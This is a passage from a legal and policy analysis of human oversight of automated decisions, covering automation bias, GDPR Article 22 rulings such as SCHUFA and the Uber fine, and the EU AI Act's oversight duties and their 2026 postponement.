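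Spanish officers could raise a VioGén rating but not lower it, so the 5% excludes cases in which an officer thought the rating too high. The more worrying possibility is that officers leave dangerous cases at a low rating. The New York Times reported in 2024 that 55 of 98 women killed after a VioGén assessment had been rated at negligible or low risk. Their files can be searched for warnings that an officer could have acted on, but the deaths do not give the system's error rate, because many women receive low ratings and survive.

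Pressure can change how often officials follow algorithmic advice even when their opinion of the software stays the same. Polish staff reportedly cited lack of time, fear of their superiors and a belief that the profiles were objective as reasons for accepting them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that American judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Judges may also worry about their own standing, since a misleading score can damage the legitimacy of whoever uses it, a concern that *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines. *Judging Risk* found that judges vary widely in how they use risk assessments and disagree about their value, so a court's average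 may describe very few of its judges.

Measuring the effect of algorithmic advice requires knowing what officials decide without seeing it. The 70% agreement rate in Dane County means little without knowing how often judges in the control group made the decision that the hidden PSA would have recommended. If they also did so 70% of the time, seeing the score had no overall effect on agreement. An agency can run the same comparison by withholding the recommendation in a random sample of cases, provided officials can still do the job properly without it.

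An agency should also compare how often officials override right and wrong advice. A rubber-stamping official overrides both at about the same very low rate, while an attentive one overrides wrong advice more often, as the Allegheny screeners did. If the agency can learn only later whether the advice was right, it has to follow up the cases and allow for outcomes it cannot observe, as Angelova and colleagues did for jailed defendants. In the meantime, computer logs can show that an official never opened a file or that she approved forty refusals in a minute, though they cannot prove that she thought about a case.

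A change in software can also reveal deference. In June 2017, a tool that advised American immigration officers on detention stopped recommending release, although the people in custody had presumably not become more dangerous. The tool now recommended detention far more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override those recommendations, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

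Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the frequent overrides by American judges a reason to worry less about automation bias. That is fair for judges, who can usually reject a score without asking permission and whose profession expects them to exercise independent judgment. But the immigration officers had supervisors who could reverse them, and the Polish staff feared theirs. Evidence from courtrooms is a poor guide to offices where rejecting the computer's advice takes time, needs approval or can harm a career.

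## What courts and regulators count as human involvement, from 2018

In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An official's signature on a decision therefore has legal consequences, even if she needs a supervisor's permission to reject the computer's advice. The GDPR does not define "solely", and regulators and courts have been working out its meaning since 2018, mostly in disputes over credit scores and drivers who find work through an app.

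### The regulators' test

Europe's national data protection regulators agreed on joint guidelines in February 2018, three months before the GDPR took effect. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by faking human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, and considers all the relevant data.

Many of the people in earlier cases would fail this test. Front-desk staff at German banks can see a score but have no authority to depart from it. Michigan's examiners also had little authority, because they had to apply the same logic trees as the software. The Dutch officials who checked high-scoring childcare claims lacked some of the relevant information, because they did not know why the scores were high.

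Under the guidelines, a decision is also still automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result. This can conflict with the first test. An analyst with full authority might read every file carefully, agree with a good model's output each time and so never change a result. It seems fairer to ask whether the result would have changed if she had disagreed, but a regulator cannot observe that directly.

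When an exception lets software decide and the applicant asks for human intervention, the guidelines set a similar standard for the review. The reviewer must reassess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. This clearly improves on the 1995 directive, which, as Bygrave reads it, let a controller refuse to consider new criteria.

The guidelines set a looser standard for when automation is "necessary" for a contract. In one example, an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a job and may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. Whether a person reads an application could then depend on how many other people apply.

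### French and Italian limits on public bodies

In 2018 France passed a law that allowed public authorities to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, upheld this in June 2018 because the law included safeguards. An authority must state that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If someone appeals to the authority, it may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. An authority also may not rely on an algorithm alone if it cannot explain the algorithm without revealing a protected secret.

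The Council also limited the use of self-learning systems. It reasoned that the authority must control an algorithm well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in terms she can understand, how it handled her case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore may not be the sole basis for a decision. Matthias had such machines in mind when he described the responsibility gap. A model that learns from past cases and then stays fixed might be acceptable if the authority approves it and can explain it. The limit does not stop officials from using a self-learning system to support their own decisions.

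Italy's main dispute was over software that the education ministry used to assign new teachers to schools and handle transfer requests. The software sent thousands of them to the wrong posts, as Biber recounts. Some teachers with autistic children had to move from Calabria, in the far south, to Prato in Tuscany. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that the rules inside such software must be fully "knowable". The ministry had to explain the method so that judges and citizens could understand it, but it did not have to publish all its code.

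In September 2019 the regional administrative court for Lazio went further, holding that automation may play only an auxiliary role in public administration because even a perfect procedure could never fully replace a human official's inquiry and judgment. This is anthropocentrism in its strict form, since no evidence about accuracy could alter the court's conclusion.

The Council of State took a more moderate position in December 2019. It accepted that public bodies could use algorithms, even for discretionary decisions, but held that an algorithm may not be the only basis for a decision. A person must be able to check the result and then confirm or reject it, which the court called "human in the loop".

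The French ruling is less demanding, because it lets suitable software decide by default as long as the person affected can appeal. The duty to explain the method was probably more useful to the teachers than a human check on each posting. Moving one teacher to a better post takes that post from another, so an official looking at a single file could not easily tell whether the software had made a mistake.

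### SCHUFA and the score that decides

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 on 7 December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. According to the judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

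SCHUFA's reply could have left OQ unable to enforce Article 22 against anyone. If an employee of the lender had signed the refusal, the lender could say that a person had made the decision, and SCHUFA could deny making any decision at all. The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the regulator to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

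The CJEU went through three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR leaves the term undefined, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court considered the concept broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden described the calculation as automated.
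- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. Since the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

The Court concluded that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit. The regulators' earlier guidelines applied Article 22 to the company that uses a profile, but left open the possibility that it could also bind the company that supplies the profile.

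The CJEU supported its reading by arguing that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank could not explain the score either, since lenders generally do not know how a bureau calculates it. The Court saw this as a gap in her protection and a way of circumventing Article 22.

Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. Germany has a statute on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it provided an exception, because the statute regulates how companies use scores and not how bureaus calculate them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court but warned that a national law authorising automated decisions must also respect the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the German court also had to establish whether the score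 had determined the refusal in OQ's case.

### What is left of the clerk's signature

The judgment makes a clerk's signature much less useful as a defence. If the lender relies heavily on the score, an automated decision has already taken place before the clerk sees the file. Her signature on the letter is little evidence of how much the score determined the outcome, which is what matters.

Heavy reliance is difficult to prove, though. The Wiesbaden court's finding was about how often refusals follow low scores. As with override rates, a high figure does not show whether people deferred to the score or independently agreed with it.

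Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia, would be more revealing. If analysts form their own views, the refusal rate should rise gradually as scores fall. A jump from 20% to 90% at the cut-off would suggest that the score determines the decision.

The judgment also creates practical problems. A bureau's legal position depends on how its customers use the score, so the same score could be a decision when one lender receives it and only information when another does. The applicant's right to human intervention applies against the controller, which for the score is the bureau, and a bureau employee can correct a false entry but cannot grant the loan.

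The judgment may help the designer whose income fell during parental leave less than it helped OQ. Her bank feeds the bureau's score and other information into its own model, which turns the light red. If a clerk then signs the refusal, that step involves only the bank and the designer, and the bank can explain its own model, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. However, the Court's broad definition of a decision does not require a third party, and a clerk who follows the red light in almost every case also draws strongly on it. That seems a good argument for applying Article 22 to the bank's model too, but the SCHUFA judgment does not settle the point.

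The SCHUFA judgment also worried public bodies that use software to choose whom to investigate. In the SyRI case, the Hague court had accepted that a risk report significantly affected the person it described, but had not decided whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22. After the SCHUFA judgment, Dutch ministers doubted whether their tax administration's profiling was lawful. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that a public body may select cases by software without a specific law, provided that a person then carries out a meaningful assessment. The body must investigate the risk of discrimination in advance and reassess it periodically. An official who receives only an unexplained high score, as in the childcare scandal, would have trouble carrying out a meaningful assessment.

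### An explanation the applicant can use

CK, an Austrian woman, could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, and the dispute eventually reached the CJEU.

On 27 February 2025 the Court settled the scholars' dispute by holding that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data.

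The Swiss data-law site datenrecht.ch summarises the test as whether the person can understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

In such an explanation, the lender might tell the designer that she earned €31,000 last year and would have got the loan with €36,000. She would then know that the fall in her income was decisive and could reply that it was temporary. She might learn less from a list of forty variables and their weights, though it would be more complete. But a lender can usually find several changes that would have reversed a refusal, and it may reveal only the one that is hardest to dispute.

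Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, summarised the result in the title of its commentary, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, "but must explain it". The applicant may never see the secret part, but someone independent of the company will. In Eric Loomis's case, by contrast, the Wisconsin court approved the use of COMPAS without seeing how it weighed his answers.

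The procedure is slow. In a case about a €10 phone contract, the administrative court in Vienna sent its questions to the CJEU in February 2022, and that stage alone took three years.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists three later cases in which national authorities applied these rules to credit checks. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority ruled that certain automated credit-scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on potential customers before visiting their homes.

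### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam appeal court

Several months before the SCHUFA judgment, drivers for Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, persuaded a court to look beyond the formal role of humans in decisions and examine what they actually did. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' software managed them. In three related cases decided on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that several of the companies' processes were automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, estimating the probability that a driver was committing fraud, and deactivating drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud.

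Uber argued that members of its risk team had examined the drivers' cases before it closed their accounts. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic.

In effect, the court put the burden of proof on the company. That is fair, because Uber employs the reviewers and has the records, while a driver cannot know how his file was reviewed. It also fits the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires a controller to be able to show that it follows the rules. An organisation that keeps no record of what its reviewers do may therefore lose its case even if some of them worked carefully.

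### The fine of 824,990,000 euros

A separate complaint from French drivers led to the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on their behalf to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led to two Dutch fines, as the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains. The first was €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and the second was €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

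In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 drivers had complained, and the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation could become permanent.

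Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. The Dutch authority considered even a temporary deactivation significant enough for Article 22, because blocked drivers could not earn anything through Uber. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board.

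Uber rejects the findings and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, instead reports that Uber "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently by automated means alone. The difference matters because the fine is for what Uber did up to 2022.

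Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it does not show how many drivers the software blocked. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, compared with a maximum of 4%. The amount therefore reflects the size of the company much more than the number of drivers affected, which is sensible if the aim is to deter large companies but does not compensate anyone. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

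Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by October 2026. A court may reduce or annul the fine. Close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators have announced has been annulled or is under legal challenge, according to an analysis that PPC Land cites.

If the authority is right that nobody looked at the deactivations, this was an easy case legally, because the authority did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough. The Amsterdam appeal court faced that harder question in 2023, when Uber could point to people who had supposedly reviewed the files.

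The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. That is reasonable when a driver has low ratings, since waiting a day to close his account is likely to do little harm. It is less obviously right for suspected fraud, where a delay could cost passengers money. An immediate short suspension with a prompt human review might be fairer to both sides. Article 22 could allow this, but only if Uber can show that an exception applies, for example that automation is necessary for its contract with the driver.

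### Signs of real review

The Dutch data protection authority has tried to make the 2018 test more practical. Its draft guidance, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on the European guidelines, scientific literature, court decisions and its staff's experience. The authority published the final version in July 2025. Reviewers must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). In the draft, the authority also expected reviewers to have real power to overrule the algorithm and to use that power when necessary.

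A regulator could turn these standards, together with the court rulings and the experiments on human oversight, into a set of checks:

| What to examine | Sign of real review | Sign of routine approval |
|---|---|---|
| Power to decide | The reviewer can change the result herself | She needs permission to disagree but not to agree |
| Information | She sees the underlying file and anything the person has added | She sees a score and a button |
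| Workload | Staff have enough hours to read the files | The number of cases makes reading them impossible |
| Reasons | They mention facts that could have changed the result | They restate the score |
| Results near the cut-off | Refusals rise gradually as scores worsen | Refusals leap at the cut-off |
| Treatment of staff | Managers examine wrong approvals as well as wrong overrides | Only overrides attract attention |

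Workload is probably the easiest of these to check, because doing so requires no access to the model or knowledge of how cases turned out. Suppose a bank refuses 1,200 applications a week and says that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, which would take 200 hours. If the bank employs two reviewers for 35 hours a week each, they have at most three and a half minutes per file, so the bank's account of its procedure is false. The calculation doesn't measure how well the reviewers use their time.

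Written reasons have become weaker evidence of human involvement. A clerk who pasted the same paragraph into every refusal used to be easy to catch, but a language model can now write a different, plausible paragraph for each applicant. A regulator could ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the software's recommendation, at least in a sample of cases. Green and Chen's participants did better when they worked this way, and the records would show how often the software changed a reviewer's mind.

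PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some organisations responding to the Dutch consultation argued that meaningful intervention becomes impossible when an algorithm relies on data and processes that people cannot understand. This is true if the reviewer's only task is to check the algorithm's reasoning. But the Allegheny screeners could resist wrong scores because they had other information about the family. A reviewer with good independent evidence may not need to understand the model, and an explanation may not much help a reviewer who lacks that evidence.

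A regulator should also check which people get a human review. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that withhold a model's prediction when it is uncertain and leave the case to a person, much as German banks send yellow cases to an analyst. Models tend to be less certain about groups that are poorly represented in past lending data. Applicants from these groups may therefore wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get, even if they are equally creditworthy. Sargeant and colleagues prefer showing the reviewer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. They argue that this carries less legal risk under British equality law but are unsure whether it leads to better decisions.

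The number of people who ask for a review is a poor guide to how well a system works. According to a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in after an automated decision.

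## Human oversight in the EU AI Act, from 2019

Under the GDPR, regulators and courts usually examine a reviewer's work after someone complains about a decision. The EU's AI Act starts earlier, by regulating how a company builds the software and whom the user appoints to supervise it. The oversight requirement began as a voluntary principle in 2019 and became law in 2024, but most of the duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

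### From a voluntary principle to a legal duty

In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy systems. Human agency and oversight was listed first, followed by technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The group considered all seven equally important, but the order reflected a widespread view that people should stay in charge.

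Besides people in and on the loop, the guidelines described a "human in command", who oversees everything a system does, including its effects on society, and can decide not to use it at all. The group thought having a person intervene in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. It also suggested that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. A technocentrist could accept this suggestion, because it treats oversight as one way of controlling risk and doesn't assume that anybody is owed a human decision.

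The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either AI for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, public benefits, policing and border control, or AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

The Act covers less software than the GDPR does. Its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Michigan's logic trees and Robodebt's income averaging would probably have fallen outside it, and so may many of the fixed-rule credit systems that HIIG found at German banks. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing of personal data, including by programs of this kind.

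### What the provider must build

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design and develop a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Suppose the designer who took parental leave gives up freelancing and applies for a staff job at a furniture company. Six hundred people apply. The company uses a tool that scores every CV and shows a recruiter the 50 highest-scoring. It ranks the designer 412th, partly because of the gap in her CV. The tool counts as high-risk because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the list with the latest changes marked.

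Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable the recruiter to do:

- Understand what the tool can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. She might need to know that its developers tested it on few CVs with career breaks, and to notice if nobody with such a break ever reaches the top 50.
- Remain aware of her own automation bias when she reads the ranking.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 61 might predict whether the company's past recruiters would have hired someone, which is different from whether she would do the job well.
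- Decide not to use the tool in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. She must be able to open application 412 and invite the designer to an interview.
- Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. Here that could mean holding back a batch of automatic rejection emails.

The provider has to give overseers the abilities listed in Article 14 only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a stop button matters more for a surgical robot than for a tool that ranks CVs. The provider's duty is to make oversight possible, so it may have complied fully even if a recruiter who could easily open any application never looks past the first 50.

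### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this requirement is a gate, while the five abilities above mostly give the overseer a switch.

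How much the second person adds depends on how independently she works. Suppose a system wrongly matches 1,000 passers-by and each checker alone would accept a tenth of the wrong matches. One checker would let 100 through. Two checkers whose mistakes were unrelated would let through about 10, but if the second always trusted the first, they would still let through 100. Real checkers probably fall in between, because a blurred photograph can fool both people.

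The EDPS distinguishes two versions of this "four-eyes" principle. In the sequential version, a second person reviews the first one's decision. In the parallel version, each person judges the case without knowing the other's view, which keeps the first judgment from influencing the second. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests the parallel version, but the article does not expressly require hiding the first person's decision from the second.

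The two-person rule has a broad exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the fields where a false match can do the most harm, so the people who most need the second check may not get it. The Act separately forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a search of recorded footage, but because of the word "solely", the signature of a clerk who hasn't looked at the evidence might be enough to satisfy the rule.

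### Before, during and after the rejection

The furniture company is the deployer, and its main duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An intern who can see the ranking but isn't allowed to change the shortlist would not qualify.

| Stage | The software company | The furniture company |
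|---|---|---|
| Before anyone applies | Tests the tool, provides for oversight and writes instructions for use | Appoints and trains overseers, and informs current staff and their representatives if the tool will assess them |
| While the tool ranks applications | Monitors how the tool performs for its customers | Follows the instructions, checks that any input data it controls are suitable, tells applicants about the tool, and suspends it if there is reason to think it presents a risk |
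| After the rejection | Investigates serious incidents and corrects faults | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months and explains the tool's role if the applicant asks |

The middle stage is the hardest to supervise because nobody actively rejects the designer. The recruiter fills the post from the first 50 applications, and everyone else gets an automatic email. To find such mistakes, the company would have to look at applications the tool had ranked low.

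The company could read a random 20 of the 550 applications that the recruiter never saw. If 10% of those applicants deserved an interview, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of them, so the company would probably learn that it had a problem. But it would have less than a 4% chance of reading the designer's application. The EDPS similarly criticises sampling because it can leave people outside the sample with undetected errors and no immediate way to correct them. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is uncertain.

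Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe who may be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. A city council that used the same recruitment tool would have to carry out this assessment, but the furniture company would not. This difference is hard to justify to applicants, since a job can matter as much as a loan. The company may still have to assess the risks to personal data under the GDPR.

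After the rejection, the designer could use the right in the European Commission's *Article 86* to a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The company need only have decided "on the basis of" the tool's output, so she has this right even if a recruiter made the final choice.

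An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right may have limited practical effect. The right covers only high-risk systems, and it does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for solely automated decisions. But it does cover much of what the GDPR misses, namely decisions in which a person took part but the software still had considerable influence.

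*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not itself provide a way to challenge them. If the designer learns that her parental leave counted against her, she can use that in a discrimination claim, but the AI Act does not oblige the company to reconsider her application.

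### Taking part and being able to intervene

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a human took part in a decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can effectively supervise the system. An organisation can therefore comply with one and break the other. The Commission has proposed amending Article 22.

For example, the furniture company might let the tool reject people automatically while a well-trained overseer watches for patterns and can stop it at any time. That could be good oversight under Article 14, but the designer's rejection would still rest solely on automated processing, so the company would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. In another company, a recruiter might read and decide every application herself, using a tool whose limitations she cannot see and which she cannot switch off. Her decisions would fall outside Article 22, but the tool's provider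 would breach Article 14.

Article 22 gives the designer rights against the company that made a decision about her, while Article 14 binds the software provider, which does not know of her. A public authority enforces Article 14. She can report a suspected breach to that authority, but she cannot demand a human review from the provider.

In small organisations the same recruiter may both choose the candidates and supervise the tool. Baum and Laux call this "role duality" and regard it as a problem for designers to solve. A recruiter who has come to judge applicants by their ranking will find it hard to notice that she defers to it. Baum and Laux point out that an overseer's intervention can also target the person in the loop, the screen that person uses, or the way the organisation runs the process. An overseer outside the recruitment team could compare the shortlists with the rankings and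 tell the manager that the recruiter had stopped using her own judgment.

Baum and Laux also explain why an overseer who rarely intervenes may still be useful. If she would have caught a bad ranking, the fact that she didn't intervene is evidence that the rankings she let through were acceptable. But an overseer who has stopped paying attention doesn't intervene either, so a lack of intervention alone doesn't show that the rankings were acceptable.

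### Awareness of bias is not prevention

Article 14 mentions automation bias but does not explain how to prevent it, and teaching participants about the bias in Skitka's experiment was only partly effective. Much of the bias also arises from conditions the provider has little control over. For example, a software company can display a warning but can't give a recruiter more time to review 600 applications.

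One defence of the Act is that it covers products as different as mammogram readers and exam software, so a single method written into law would suit few of them. The Act leaves the details to technical standards and makes the deployer responsible for training and support. Awareness is also not the only protection, since overseers must be able to interpret and reject the output.

Interpretation tools can make automation bias worse. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. Other research has found that explanations reduce overreliance when the task is difficult, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. A provider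 therefore cannot assume that adding an explanation satisfies Article 14. It would have to test the explanation on people like those who will use it, and include wrong recommendations in the tests.

### How good is "effective"?

The Act requires effective oversight but sets no threshold for effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist can establish that a recruiter has had training and that an override button exists, but not that she ever notices a wrongly rejected candidate.

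Experiments can measure how often human reviewers catch a system's mistakes, but small ones leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a company slips 50 strong applications into the low-ranked pile and its recruiters find 40 of them. Their true success rate is likely to be between about 67% and 89%. Many employers would struggle to run even this test. The system's provider could run a larger one, but its volunteers would not face the customer's deadlines or fear the customer's managers.

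The threshold for effective oversight could reasonably be left open, because missing one error in five might be tolerable in a tool that suggests training courses but terrible in cancer screening. Article 14 accordingly requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The law could still set a minimum without fixing a general threshold. The EDPS takes "effective" to mean that human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that definition, an overseer who spoils one good decision for every bad one she corrects is ineffective in any field.

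A study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that some oversight would fail this test. The EDPS reports that the researchers ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether those interests were stated or only implied. If these findings hold, the fairness of the shortlist depends heavily on the tool and the employer, and the human supervisor does little to correct either.

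### An overseer without protection

The overseer is in some ways a new legal role, held by a named employee who stands between a system and the people it affects. Critics fear that overseers will have little power despite their title. Green's warning about shifting blame also applies here, and the EDPS cautions against making overseers "convenient scapegoats" when something fails.

It gives a British example of supervisors who lacked the power to intervene. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The external advisory group that Ofqual had set up could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

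The Act addresses part of this criticism. It requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, and it places its duties and fines on organisations. A deployer that appoints an overseer without authority is itself in breach and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Under the GDPR, an organisation may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job, and the officer reports to the highest level of management. The AI Act gives its human overseer neither guarantee. She is protected as a whistleblower if she reports a breach of the Act, but not if her manager moves her to other work because she overrides the tool too often. A similar rule against retaliation would place little burden on employers and would give her "authority" more substance.

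### The EDPS's conditions for real oversight

In its 2025 briefing the EDPS adopted four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. Each is necessary for oversight to be effective:

- The system gives the overseer a means to intervene and override its decisions.
- She has access to the information she needs to understand and evaluate them.
- She has agency, which means she is really free to override the system when that is appropriate.
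- She has "fitting intentions", which means she is trying to reduce the risks to the people affected.

Article 14 broadly covers the first two, and the authority required by Article 26 covers much of the third. The fourth has no clear counterpart in either article, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals seem to have lacked it. The EDPS also cites Robodebt, where staff processed debt notices under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Software cannot give overseers good intentions, and an employer that profits from unfair results has little reason to encourage them.

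The EDPS therefore places most of the burden on organisations, which should provide stable jobs, fair pay and enough time to review each case. Training should include examples of the system's failures, because there is evidence that seeing failures reduces automation bias. The people affected should be able to report errors and hear what changed as a result.

To keep overseers alert, the EDPS suggests checks like those in airport security, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them. Bainbridge's objection to planted failures is weaker here, because screeners look for threats in luggage, and a planted weapon need not make them distrust their equipment. In recruitment, planting a strong application near the bottom of a tool's ranking might well lower the recruiter's trust in the tool, but that could be desirable if she trusts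 it too much.

The EDPS also recommends that institutions build in distrust of the overseer, as Johann Laux has proposed. An organisation would have to justify its use of the system, rotate its overseers, involve several people in decisions, limit each body's powers, answer in court and publish the results of tests on its oversight. Rotation might have helped in some of the offices described earlier, where staff had got into the habit of approving everything, but it would also remove people just as they learned the job.

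Most of these measures are plausible inferences from past failures, but few come with evidence of how much they would improve decisions. The EDPS acknowledges part of the problem by calling for standard ways to measure how well oversight works. It also argues that some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, should not be used at all, however good the supervision.

### The postponement of 2026

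The duties for listed uses such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to apply.

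| Duties | Now apply from |
|---|---|
| Articles 14, 26 and 27 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| The same duties for other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

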